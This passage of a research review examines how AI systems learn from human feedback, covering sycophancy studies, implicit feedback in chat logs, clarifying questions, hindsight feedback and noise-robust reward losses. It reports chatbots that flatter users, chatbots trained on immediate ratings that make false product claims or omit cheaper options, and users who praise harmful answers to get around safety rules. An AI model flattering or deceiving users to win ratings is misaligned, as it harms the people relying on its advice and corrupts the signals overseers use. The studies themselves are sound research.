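The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them at fault, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of a supportive reply compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

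| Participant's rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People gave better ratings to the replies that left them less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was a person rated the writer more highly, but the reply influenced both groups' judgment of the conflict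 about equally.

Cheng and colleagues compared supportive replies with disapproving ones. They left out a neutral condition because readers often took neutral replies as support. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of being criticised. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have deserved support. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of misplaced agreement, although they relied on one online community's opinion of who was at fault.

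These ratings may accurately record how much people liked a reply, but they contain a systematic error if the developer wants to learn how well the reply served them. OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction may not remove this error if the company measures satisfaction by whether people come back, because supportive replies also made participants more inclined to return.

In a smaller experiment, Braden Hall and William Hart asked 438 participants to each choose a relationship problem and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its usual settings. People who talked to the validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth.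 The study appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, and Lee (2026) summarises it in Korean in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*.

The unmodified chatbot had about the same effect as the validating one. As Lee notes, this suggests that ordinary chatbots already lean towards validation. But the learning was self-reported, and people may write more just because they have to defend themselves. Each participant also used only one chatbot, so none chose between the three.

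*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment in which 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

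### Feedback inside conversations

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button records only whether a user liked a response, but users often explain what they want in their next message. A request such as "Could you label the y-axis in this plot?" implies that the first plot fell short. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* looked for such implicit feedback in two large collections of real conversations. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, where people go to test models. WildChat comes from people who received free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations.

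The researchers read 109 conversations in full. Feedback made up more than half of users' messages in the later turns of long conversations, and most of it was negative. The researchers then used a language model to find feedback in far more conversations and looked for causes of complaints other than poor answers. Refusals were not the main cause. They made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere. Badly written requests also did little to explain the complaints, since the requests that led to them were slightly worse than average in LMSYS and no worse than average in WildChat.

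Praise was harder to interpret because it followed different kinds of requests in the two datasets. In WildChat, it tended to follow clear and demanding requests that the model had handled well. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were the worst written of all, and many came from users who were trying to get around the model's safety rules. These users praised harmful answers to encourage the model to continue. Rewarding every praised answer would therefore reward some of the behaviour that safety training is meant to prevent.

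The team next tested whether complaints could improve a model. They took 20,000 conversations from each collection and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to the original requests. It did this with or without seeing the user's complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. The table shows the results for WildChat on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. Higher scores are better.

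| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, labelled only as praised or criticised | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers to criticised requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

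Using the content of users' complaints gave the best scores on the short questions in MT-Bench, but on the longer questions in WildBench it did worse than ignoring that content. With the LMSYS data, using the content also lowered scores on WildBench, and on MT-Bench it helped only Vicuna. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from imitating a stronger model, and imitating its answers to random requests worked just as well.

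The researchers suggest that WildBench may be too hard for this kind of training, or that its detailed requests leave few unstated preferences to infer. The training data makes the second explanation plausible. If a user asked for a plot and later wanted labels, the small model learned to add labels to the original request, which had not mentioned them. This helps when a request is vague, but the model will do worse if it adds unrequested features to a precise one.

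Errors in detecting feedback may also have contributed. In the fully annotated conversations, the detection program found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

### Can language models judge the value of feedback?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They argue that language-model judges, which both benchmarks use, fail to detect the improvements that feedback brings.

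The experiment used answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics and programming. A language model inserted one error into each answer, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial condition from a database command, and repeated this for four types of error. A large and a small model then tried to improve the faulty answers with different amounts of simulated feedback.

| What the model learned from the feedback | Errors fixed, large model | Errors fixed, small model |
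|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The feedback in the second row is the closest to a thumbs-down. It improved both models, but only about a third as much as a full explanation did.

The team also used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. With the user's complaint, the large model resolved the problem in 89% of cases, up from 70% without it, and the small model's rate rose from 26% to 53%. The researchers then selected the cases where only the answer written with feedback solved the problem, and used a strong language model to judge which answer was better. It chose the successful answer in 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. For the inserted errors, the figures were 55% and 81%. Changes of style tended to sway the judge, and it did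 worse on problems that a model could not solve without help.

The inserted errors are the better evidence, because they made the answers wrong whatever the user wanted. In the real conversations, the judge saw the user's request but not the later complaint, so it could not know about a wish the user had not yet expressed. Success there meant addressing the complaint, which favors a model that has read it. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on whether an answer to a real complaint had succeeded (kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors).

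The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that a user's complaint helps a model fix the answer that provoked it. The earlier study asked whether complaints from thousands of users make a model better at answering new requests, which is harder to achieve. A biased judge could explain why feedback appeared to hurt performance on WildBench, where the problems are more difficult. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, so their study does not show that the WildBench losses were only apparent. They expect their finding to hold in training too, and cite Jin and colleagues (2025) and Buening and colleagues (2026), who did train models on users' conversations.

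Much feedback is also unsuitable for a shared reward model even when its meaning is clear. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not shown that the first recipe was bad for other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model judge whether real complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it found that only 48% should.

### What usage data leave out

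An A/B test can show whether an update changes how users react, because users are assigned to it at random, but not which part of the update made the difference. A developer would have to test eight versions to separate the effects of three changes and all their combinations, and 1,024 versions for ten changes. OpenAI says its updates often combine many small adjustments. Even if it tests each adjustment carefully, it is therefore likely to miss some harmful combinations.

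Most users never press a feedback button, and those who do may differ from the rest. Suppose 1,000 people see a flattering answer and another 1,000 see an accurate one. The flattering answer satisfies 600 people, and 5% of them are delighted enough to press thumbs-up. The accurate answer satisfies 800, but only 1% of them press thumbs-up. In both groups, 2% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down. The flattering answer receives 30 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down, or 79% approval, while the accurate one receives 8 and 4, or 67%, even though it satisfied more people. Surveying a random sample of users would show that the accurate answer was more satisfying, provided that most of them replied.

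Logs also rarely record what a person was trying to do. In LMSYS, users who praised rule-breaking answers produced the same positive label as users who were grateful for help. Coding agents, which edit software on a user's behalf, present the same problem. A programmer who accepts an edit may have tested it or only glanced at it, and one who interrupts the agent may have spotted a mistake or changed their mind about the task. Even a complete record of accepted edits and interruptions would not be enough to tell these cases apart, unless it also showed whether the programmer ran the code or later undid the change.

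## Trials of better ways to ask for feedback

Developers who rely on usage logs have to guess what people meant. If they have the system ask for feedback instead, they can choose what to ask, when to ask and what people know when they answer. Researchers have tried changing each of these, mostly in small studies.

### Questions that distinguish between goals

A good question is one that people with different goals would answer differently. Expected information gain measures this as the average reduction in uncertainty about the goal. The unit of uncertainty is the bit. If a question has two possible answers and the probability of answer A is p, the uncertainty about the answer is

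H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected information gain is then

gain = H(average of p over the goals) − average of H(p) over the goals

where both averages give more weight to more probable goals. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would still be if the system knew the goal.

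Suppose a robot carrying a cup assigns equal probability to two goals, one in which being late is a minor fault and one in which it is a serious fault. The robot can ask the person to compare a slow route with a risky fast one, or to compare two nearly identical routes.

| Question | Chance of answer A, lateness minor | Chance of answer A, lateness serious | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the goal were known | Gain |
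|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or fast route | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Two nearly identical routes | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

Both answers are equally hard to predict, but only the comparison of slow and fast routes reveals anything about the goal. A system that asks the questions whose answers it can least predict could therefore waste them all on near-identical routes. Chatbot developers would make the same mistake by sending raters the pairs that a reward model scores as close to even, since many of those pairs contain two equally good answers. A better method is to train several reward models and choose pairs on which they disagree. The estimated information gain is 0.53 bits if half the models give answer A a 90% chance of being preferred and half give it 10%, but zero if they all give it 50%.

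One answer about the slow and fast routes raises the probability of the goal it favours from 50% to 90%. Asking the same question again would add only about 0.21 bits on average if the person's mistakes were independent, and nothing if they repeated their first answer from memory. Repeated questions are therefore more useful for checking consistency than for learning about the goal.

The calculation depends on the robot's model of how the person answers. If the person cannot tell the routes apart and guesses, the robot will still become 90% confident after one answer, and half the time it will favour the wrong goal. Choosing informative questions speeds up learning but cannot correct a mistake in that model.

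### Asking only when the answer would change the action

If two possible goals call for the same action, a robot gains nothing by finding out which is correct. Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) use this fact to decide when a robot should ask for help in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*.

In their example, a robot sorts objects into bins for vegetables, toys and orange things. A carrot could go in the vegetable bin or the orange one. The robot decides what to do in four steps:

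1. A prediction model gives a confidence score to each intention the person might have.
2. The robot keeps every intention that scores at least λ, a chosen threshold.
3. It plans the best action for each of these intentions.
4. If all the plans lead to the same action, the robot carries it out. If they differ, it asks the person.

Suppose the threshold is 20%, and for a carrot the model gives 50% to "vegetables" and 45% to "orange things". The robot asks, because the two intentions lead to different bins. If the 45% had gone to "produce", the robot would have put the carrot in the vegetable bin without asking.

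The confidence scores may be wrong, so the researchers set the threshold using 400 practice scenarios in which they knew the person's intention. They also adjusted how sharply the model separates likely intentions from unlikely ones. For a navigation task, they chose settings that guaranteed, with 99% probability, that the robot's set would include the right action in at least 85% of new scenarios.

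In the simulated navigation task, a robot car had to avoid another car, whose simulated human driver had secretly chosen one of five narrow hallways. The table compares the method with four alternatives.

| Method | Successful runs | Runs with a request for help |
|---|---|---|
| Lidard and colleagues' method | 86% | 27% |
| KnowNo, an earlier method that adjusts only the threshold | 87% | 58% |
| Adding actions until their raw scores reach a set total | 86% | 54% |
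| Asking when overall uncertainty is high | 61% | 3% |
| Never asking | 59% | 0% |

The new method asked for help in 27% of runs and succeeded 27 percentage points more often than a robot that never asked. KnowNo asked in 58% of runs and gained only one more point, so nearly all of its extra questions were unnecessary. Lidard and colleagues report that the method reduced human help by 5% to 30% across their experiments. They probably mean percentage points, since the drop from 58% to 27% is a relative reduction of more than half.

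The guarantee holds only if new scenarios resemble the practice ones. It also assumes that a person asked for help always reveals their true intention, which would not be the case if they misread the question or had no settled preference.

### Clarifying questions in chatbots

Chatbots also have to choose between guessing and asking, but always asking delays even users whose requests were already clear. Suppose a wrong guess wastes two minutes of a user's time and a clarifying question takes 20 seconds. Asking then saves time only if the chance of a wrong guess is above one in six. Now suppose that 20 of 100 requests are ambiguous, each with a 30% chance of a wrong guess, and the other 80 are clear, each with a 2% chance.

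| Policy | Time lost over 100 requests |
|---|---|
| Never ask | 15 minutes |
| Always ask | 33 minutes |
| Ask only about the ambiguous requests | 10 minutes |

With these invented figures, a chatbot that always asks for clarification wastes more than twice as much time as one that never does. The benefit of asking depends on the chatbot recognising which requests are ambiguous.

In experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, users' complaints helped models fix their answers. A model might get some of the same information by asking a clarifying question before its first answer, but the gain would probably be smaller, because people often notice what they want only after seeing an answer that lacks it.

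Training on automatic judges' scores can make chatbots less likely to ask clarifying questions. In the test by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, these questions scored lower than answers that covered several interpretations. Such answers may well be better when each interpretation takes only a sentence. But when a judge scores a question on its own, the score leaves out the better answer that would follow, so a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to guess even when asking would save the user time. Developers could avoid this by scoring the whole conversation.

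### Robots that name what they are unsure about

Clarifying questions usually ask for words, but a robot can also ask for another demonstration. Suppose a person guides a robot's arm as it carries coffee across a table. They always keep the cup upright, but the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. Either the laptop doesn't matter to them, or they were too busy with the cup to think about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe this ambiguity with the formula

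P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i(τ))

Here τ is a movement; φ_i(τ) measures one feature of it, such as distance from the laptop; θ_i is how much the person cares about that feature; and β_i is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product of θ_i and β_i affects the demonstrations. If the person paid no attention to the laptop, β_i is zero and the demonstrations fit any value of θ_i.

The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. It judges the variation by comparing it with simulations in which a demonstrator either pursued or ignored each feature. A language model first removes features that people are unlikely to care about, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain how to handle, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns the reward, it relies mainly on the new demonstrations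 for that feature and on the old ones for the other features.

In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, this method learned the reward faster than asking about random features. The size of the advantage depended on which features the simulated person had neglected.

The researchers also tested the approach with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person taught the robot under three conditions: the robot only asked for more demonstrations, first showed the movement it had learned, or named the neglected feature. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the true quality of the movements that the learned reward ranked highest. A change of 1 would span the whole range from the worst movement to the best.

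| What the robot did before asking | Change in quality | Workload score | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current movement | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature was the only method that improved the reward. The gain was small, about 2% of the range, and most of it came from the change in weights. When Merker and colleagues weighted all demonstrations equally, those from the naming condition made the reward slightly worse (−0.017). When they applied the new weights in every condition, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant.

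Still, naming the feature changed what people demonstrated. Most participants reported concentrating on the named feature, whereas those who watched the robot's movement often misjudged what it had failed to learn. The researchers argue that the new weights are justified only after a feature has been named, because otherwise the robot cannot know what the person was attending to. The differences in workload and preference were not statistically significant. Some participants preferred to watch a movement because it gave them something concrete to correct.

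The study did not test whether the robot could find the neglected feature with real people, because the researchers always supplied the correct one. They had also told participants that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop. In ordinary use, asking people to demonstrate how to handle the laptop could lead them to treat it as important even if they don't care about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether the feature matters.

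### Changing how people make comparisons

Designers usually adjust their model of how people give feedback, but they can also influence people to answer the way the model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested the second approach with a delivery game. Participants learned the rules, such as losing a point per move and gaining 50 for reaching the destination, and then compared short clips of a vehicle. Because the researchers had set the points, they knew the true reward and could check how well a learning program recovered it.

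They encouraged people to judge clips either by partial return, the points earned within the clip, or by regret, the loss compared with the best possible behaviour. They tried three methods:

- Showing the quantity. The screen displayed each clip's partial return to 39 people and its regret to 43, while 42 others saw neither. Nobody was told to use the numbers.
- Training. Ten people per condition learned to calculate one of the quantities and practised choosing by it, with corrections. Ten others received no such training.
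- Rewording the question. Nine people per condition answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (partial return), "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (regret) or the neutral "Which path do you prefer?"

The table shows how often people chose the clip that the intended formula favoured. The last column shows whether a program that assumed the same formula was more likely to learn a reward that produced near-optimal driving.

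| Method | Formula | Choices that fit, without the method | Choices that fit, with the method | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
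| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

Showing people the quantity had large effects but isn't practical, because calculating it requires the reward that the system is trying to learn. Training is practical but roughly doubled the length of a session. Rewording the question takes no extra effort, but it moved choices towards partial return by only about ten percentage points and had no significant effect on choices for regret.

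Without any intervention, people's choices fitted regret better than partial return in every experiment. People also found regret the more sensible rule, rating their agreement with it after training at 6.3 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for partial return.

Making people's choices fit the assumed formula did not always improve the learned reward. People trained to use partial return followed it much more closely, but the program learned worse rewards from their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of partial return, which remains even when people follow the formula exactly.

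Training for regret did not carry over to a new game with a spaceship and different points. The researchers suspect that people were tired after learning a difficult calculation and then a second set of rules. People trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return, and rated their ability to work out the quantity at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for the partial return group. But their average rating for difficulty in concentrating was only 2.4 out of 7, close to "very easy". Training may also have had little room to improve people's choices, because 72.9% of untrained people's choices already fitted regret.

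The results for learned rewards are less certain than those for choices because the researchers compared curves without a statistical test. In the new game, regret training appeared to improve the learned reward even though people's choices fitted regret no better than before, so some of these improvements may be due to chance. The training and rewording experiments also had only about ten people per group, and the tests compared hundreds of individual choices from them, which can make an effect look more certain than it is.

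The training groups may also have differed because the researchers excluded people who failed a test of the rules or made an obviously bad choice. This removed 9 of 19 people in both the untrained group and the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group.

New wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each clip ended. The question did not significantly increase how much people used that criterion, but it moved their choices towards regret. A developer who changes a question therefore needs to check how people interpret it.

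### Telling teachers what the robot learned

People may teach a robot badly because they misunderstand how it learns. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) tested whether it helps to tell teachers how far their intentions differ from what the robot has learned.

In their online study, 150 people taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle like sudoku with coloured shapes. In each of up to 25 rounds, a participant showed the robot three tokens and wrote down what they meant to teach. The robot could see only the tokens. If all three had different colours, for example, it learned the idea of unique colours. A language model compared the written intention with the result and calculated

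mismatch = 1 − (learned concepts that the teacher intended / all concepts learned)

The mismatch score was 1 if the robot learned nothing. One group received feedback based on the running average of this score, another heard only whether the robot had learned something in the last round, and a third received neither.

| Feedback to the teacher | Average share of the maximum score |
|---|---|
| How well the result matched the intention | 80.9% |
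| Whether the robot learned anything | 73.4% |
| None | 68.3% |

Someone who tries to teach "large" but shows three small tokens will teach the robot "small". Simple performance feedback would count this as a success and could encourage the person to repeat the mistake, whereas the mismatch score would be 1.

The advantage over no feedback is fairly convincing, but the advantage over performance feedback is not, because it only just passed a one-sided test (t = 1.66) and would have a p-value of about 0.10 in a two-sided test. The mismatch score also gave more detail than a yes or no, which could explain part of the benefit even if intentions were irrelevant.

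The questionnaire does not support Richter and colleagues' conclusion that the mismatch feedback improved people's understanding of the robot. On a five-point scale, people who received this feedback rated the accuracy of their mental model at 2.06, slightly below the other groups (2.24 and 2.28). They also felt less sure how the score worked than people with performance feedback did. They may have taught better simply because the feedback steered them away from methods that failed.

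The formula also has a gap, because it ignores concepts that the teacher intended but the robot did not learn. If someone tries to teach unique shapes and unique colours and the robot learns only the colours, the formula gives a mismatch of 0, although the paper's example gives 0.5. A teacher who saw this perfect score would not know that the robot had failed to learn the shapes.

### Asking after the consequences

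People can also give better feedback if they give it later. Robots can learn from when someone chooses to correct them, but developers can also choose when to ask for a rating. Someone who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation has to predict whether the product will suit them, and the chatbot's claims influence that prediction. If it falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the customer may leave the conversation delighted but be disappointed when the television arrives.

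Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for feedback after people have seen the consequences, which a program can simulate. They compare two estimates of the benefit U to the user:

- foresight: the average of U over what the person believes after the conversation
- hindsight: the average of U over outcomes from a simulation that has not seen the conversation

A chatbot can raise the foresight estimate by making false claims, but not the hindsight estimate, because a false claim does not change whether the simulated television has 8K resolution. The chatbot can still affect the result through what the person decides to buy, which is the influence a developer wants to reward.

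People also need to see far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if a person sees the first N steps of the consequences, the unseen remainder can change the reward gap between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after 50. The result covers only the missing future and assumes that the consequences people see are accurate.

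The researchers trained small Llama models to advise customers choosing between three products. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two conversations was better. With immediate feedback, it judged straight after the conversation. With hindsight, it first learned whether the product had the required feature. The true benefit was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The table shows results for a model trained by reinforcement learning, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

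| Feedback used in training | Simulated satisfaction | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit fell. The researchers saw similar patterns when they trained chatbots to recommend restaurants and courses. Training on shopping conversations also affected other tasks. On a benchmark of false or invented statements, average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight feedback.

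Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots with 200 people. Each participant received a shopping task, such as finding an 8K television. They asked a chatbot for information, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the task's requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
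|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome were almost identical, so a company that asked customers only at the end of a conversation would have missed the difference. This is good evidence that delaying a rating can reveal harm that an immediate one misses, at least when the outcome is easy to check.

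The evidence about training on people's own delayed judgments is weaker, because a language model supplied all the training feedback. In a separate check, the researchers showed each of ten pairs of conversations to 30 people, and the majority agreed with the language model every time. However, if the majority agreed with the model on only 75% of such pairs, ten matches out of ten would still occur about 6% of the time. A majority vote also hides disagreement between individuals.

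The method depends on the quality of the simulation, but replacing the large simulator with a much smaller model reduced the true benefit only from 0.18 to 0.12. In these tests, however, the simulator mainly had to report whether a product had a listed feature. Predicting the effects of medical or career advice would be much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex situations will need more elaborate simulations.

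They argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, because its answers cannot affect them. It can still learn to exploit those errors, just as a policy can exploit a reward model's fixed errors. If a simulator consistently overestimates how long one brand of laptop lasts, training will favour a chatbot that recommends that brand.

A chatbot can also exploit what the simulation leaves out. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 as the only suitable option, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The customer later learned that the racks were adjustable but not that a cheaper model existed, so they had no reason to complain. Showing the customer the other options in the simulation would have exposed the omission.

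## Trials of better ways to interpret feedback

Developers cannot always go back to the people who gave the feedback. They may have bought a dataset years ago, and most users who press thumbs-down never return to explain why. Developers can still change how a system learns from the feedback it already has. Every method for doing this assumes that the feedback contains a particular kind of error, and it can fail if the real errors are different.

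### Correcting for random flips

The simplest case is a faulty button that reverses a known share e of all labels, whatever the person meant. Let L(A) be the ordinary loss for a label that favours answer A, and L(B) the loss for one that favours B. The developer needs a corrected loss, L̃, that equals the ordinary loss on average after the flips. If the person chose A, this means

(1 − e) · L̃(A) + e · L̃(B) = L(A)

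and if they chose B, it means

(1 − e) · L̃(B) + e · L̃(A) = L(B)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtracting, eliminates L̃(B) and leaves

L̃(A) = [(1 − e) · L(A) − e · L(B)] / (1 − 2e)

At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for the reversed label. If the person chose A and the model scores A higher by 2, the ordinary loss is 0.13 for label A and 2.13 for label B, and the corrected losses are −0.54 and 2.79. The button records A 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, or about 0.13, which matches the ordinary loss with a working button. If people prefer A 88% of the time, training on these labels with the ordinary loss gives a score gap of about 1, while the corrected loss gives the real gap of 2.

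The correction can fail if the developer overestimates the flip rate. If the button actually reverses 10% of labels, the recorded share for A is 80.5%. Correcting for 20% gives a share of 100.8%, which no reward gap can fit, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The corrected loss for a single label also has no lower limit. A large network that memorises its labels can therefore keep reducing the loss by becoming more certain of each one, including the flipped ones.

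Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that does not require the flip rate. Let z be how much higher the model scores the recorded choice than the other answer. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K. With a flip rate of e, the average loss is then

(1 − e) · ℓ(z) + e · ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e) · ℓ(z) + eK

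When the flip rate is below 50%, flipping labels only multiplies the loss by a positive number and adds a constant, so the same reward model minimises the loss with or without the flips.

The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(z)), is one symmetric loss. It reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns a very low probability. If the model gives a recorded choice a probability of 5%, that label has an influence of 0.95 in ordinary Bradley–Terry training but only about 0.05 with the sigmoid loss.

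However, symmetric losses preserve the order of answers but not the size of the gaps between their rewards. Whether 73% or 99% of labels favour answer A over B, the average loss is lowest when the gap is infinitely wide. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the right order is enough for a policy to improve on the one it started from. But choosing between risky actions, such as a slow route that always makes a delivery late and a fast one that might spill it, also requires knowing the size of the gaps.

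The researchers compared the two approaches by reversing labels at random in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback and training a small Llama model on 20,000 comparisons from each. For robust DPO (rDPO), which uses the corrected loss, they supplied the rate at which they had reversed labels. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

| Training method | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
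|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

Using the known flip rate gave rDPO no advantage over ordinary DPO. Random flips mostly shrink reward gaps without changing the order of answers, so there may have been little to correct. The rate also excluded any errors already in the datasets. The sigmoid loss did better, but it also performed best when the researchers had added no flips, so the added flips can't explain all of its advantage. It may have been less affected by the existing errors, or it may suit this kind of training better.

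Neither loss can correct a bias that most raters share. If raters choose a long answer over a better short one in 62% of comparisons, a reward model trained with a symmetric loss learns to score the long answer higher and widens the gap between the two scores without limit. Nishimori and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis assumes the same flip rate for every item, although people probably make more mistakes when two answers are similar.

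### Errors that vary from item to item

In May 2026, Pan and colleagues proposed SelectiveRM, a method designed to find the individual labels that are wrong. It assumes that similar answers deserve similar labels. If ten answers give nearly the same dangerous advice, and annotators marked nine as harmful and one as harmless, the harmless label is probably a mistake.

The method finds such labels with optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections of items at the lowest total cost. Here it matches labelled answers with the reward model's predictions. The cost of matching answer i with the prediction for answer j is

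C_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j)

where z_i and z_j are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the two answers, r_i is the recorded label and r̂_j is the predicted one. A match is cheap if the answers are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. The program has to match only a chosen fraction of the data, so it leaves out the labels that are most expensive to match. It then trains the reward model on the rest and repeats the process.

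The best fraction to keep was roughly one minus the flip rate, so the developer still needs some idea of how many labels are wrong. Pan and colleagues also warn that the method may fail when errors look like a consistent pattern. If annotators had wrongly marked nine of the ten dangerous answers as harmless, the program would probably discard the one correct label.

A few trusted labels can help with this problem. In October 2026 an overlapping team, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, used them to estimate two error rates for each answer x. The first, μ(x), is the chance that a good answer is recorded as bad, and the second, ν(x), is the chance that a bad answer is recorded as good. The method has four steps:

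1. Set aside a small set of answers with trusted labels.
2. Train a network to predict μ and ν for each remaining answer, and use them to estimate its true label.
3. Adjust the network until these estimates resemble the trusted data, using optimal transport to measure the difference.
4. Train the reward model with a loss that corrects for the predicted error rates.

For an answer recorded as good, the corrected loss is

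[(1 − ν) · L(good) − μ · L(bad)] / (1 − μ − ν)

and for one recorded as bad, it is

[(1 − μ) · L(bad) − ν · L(good)] / (1 − μ − ν)

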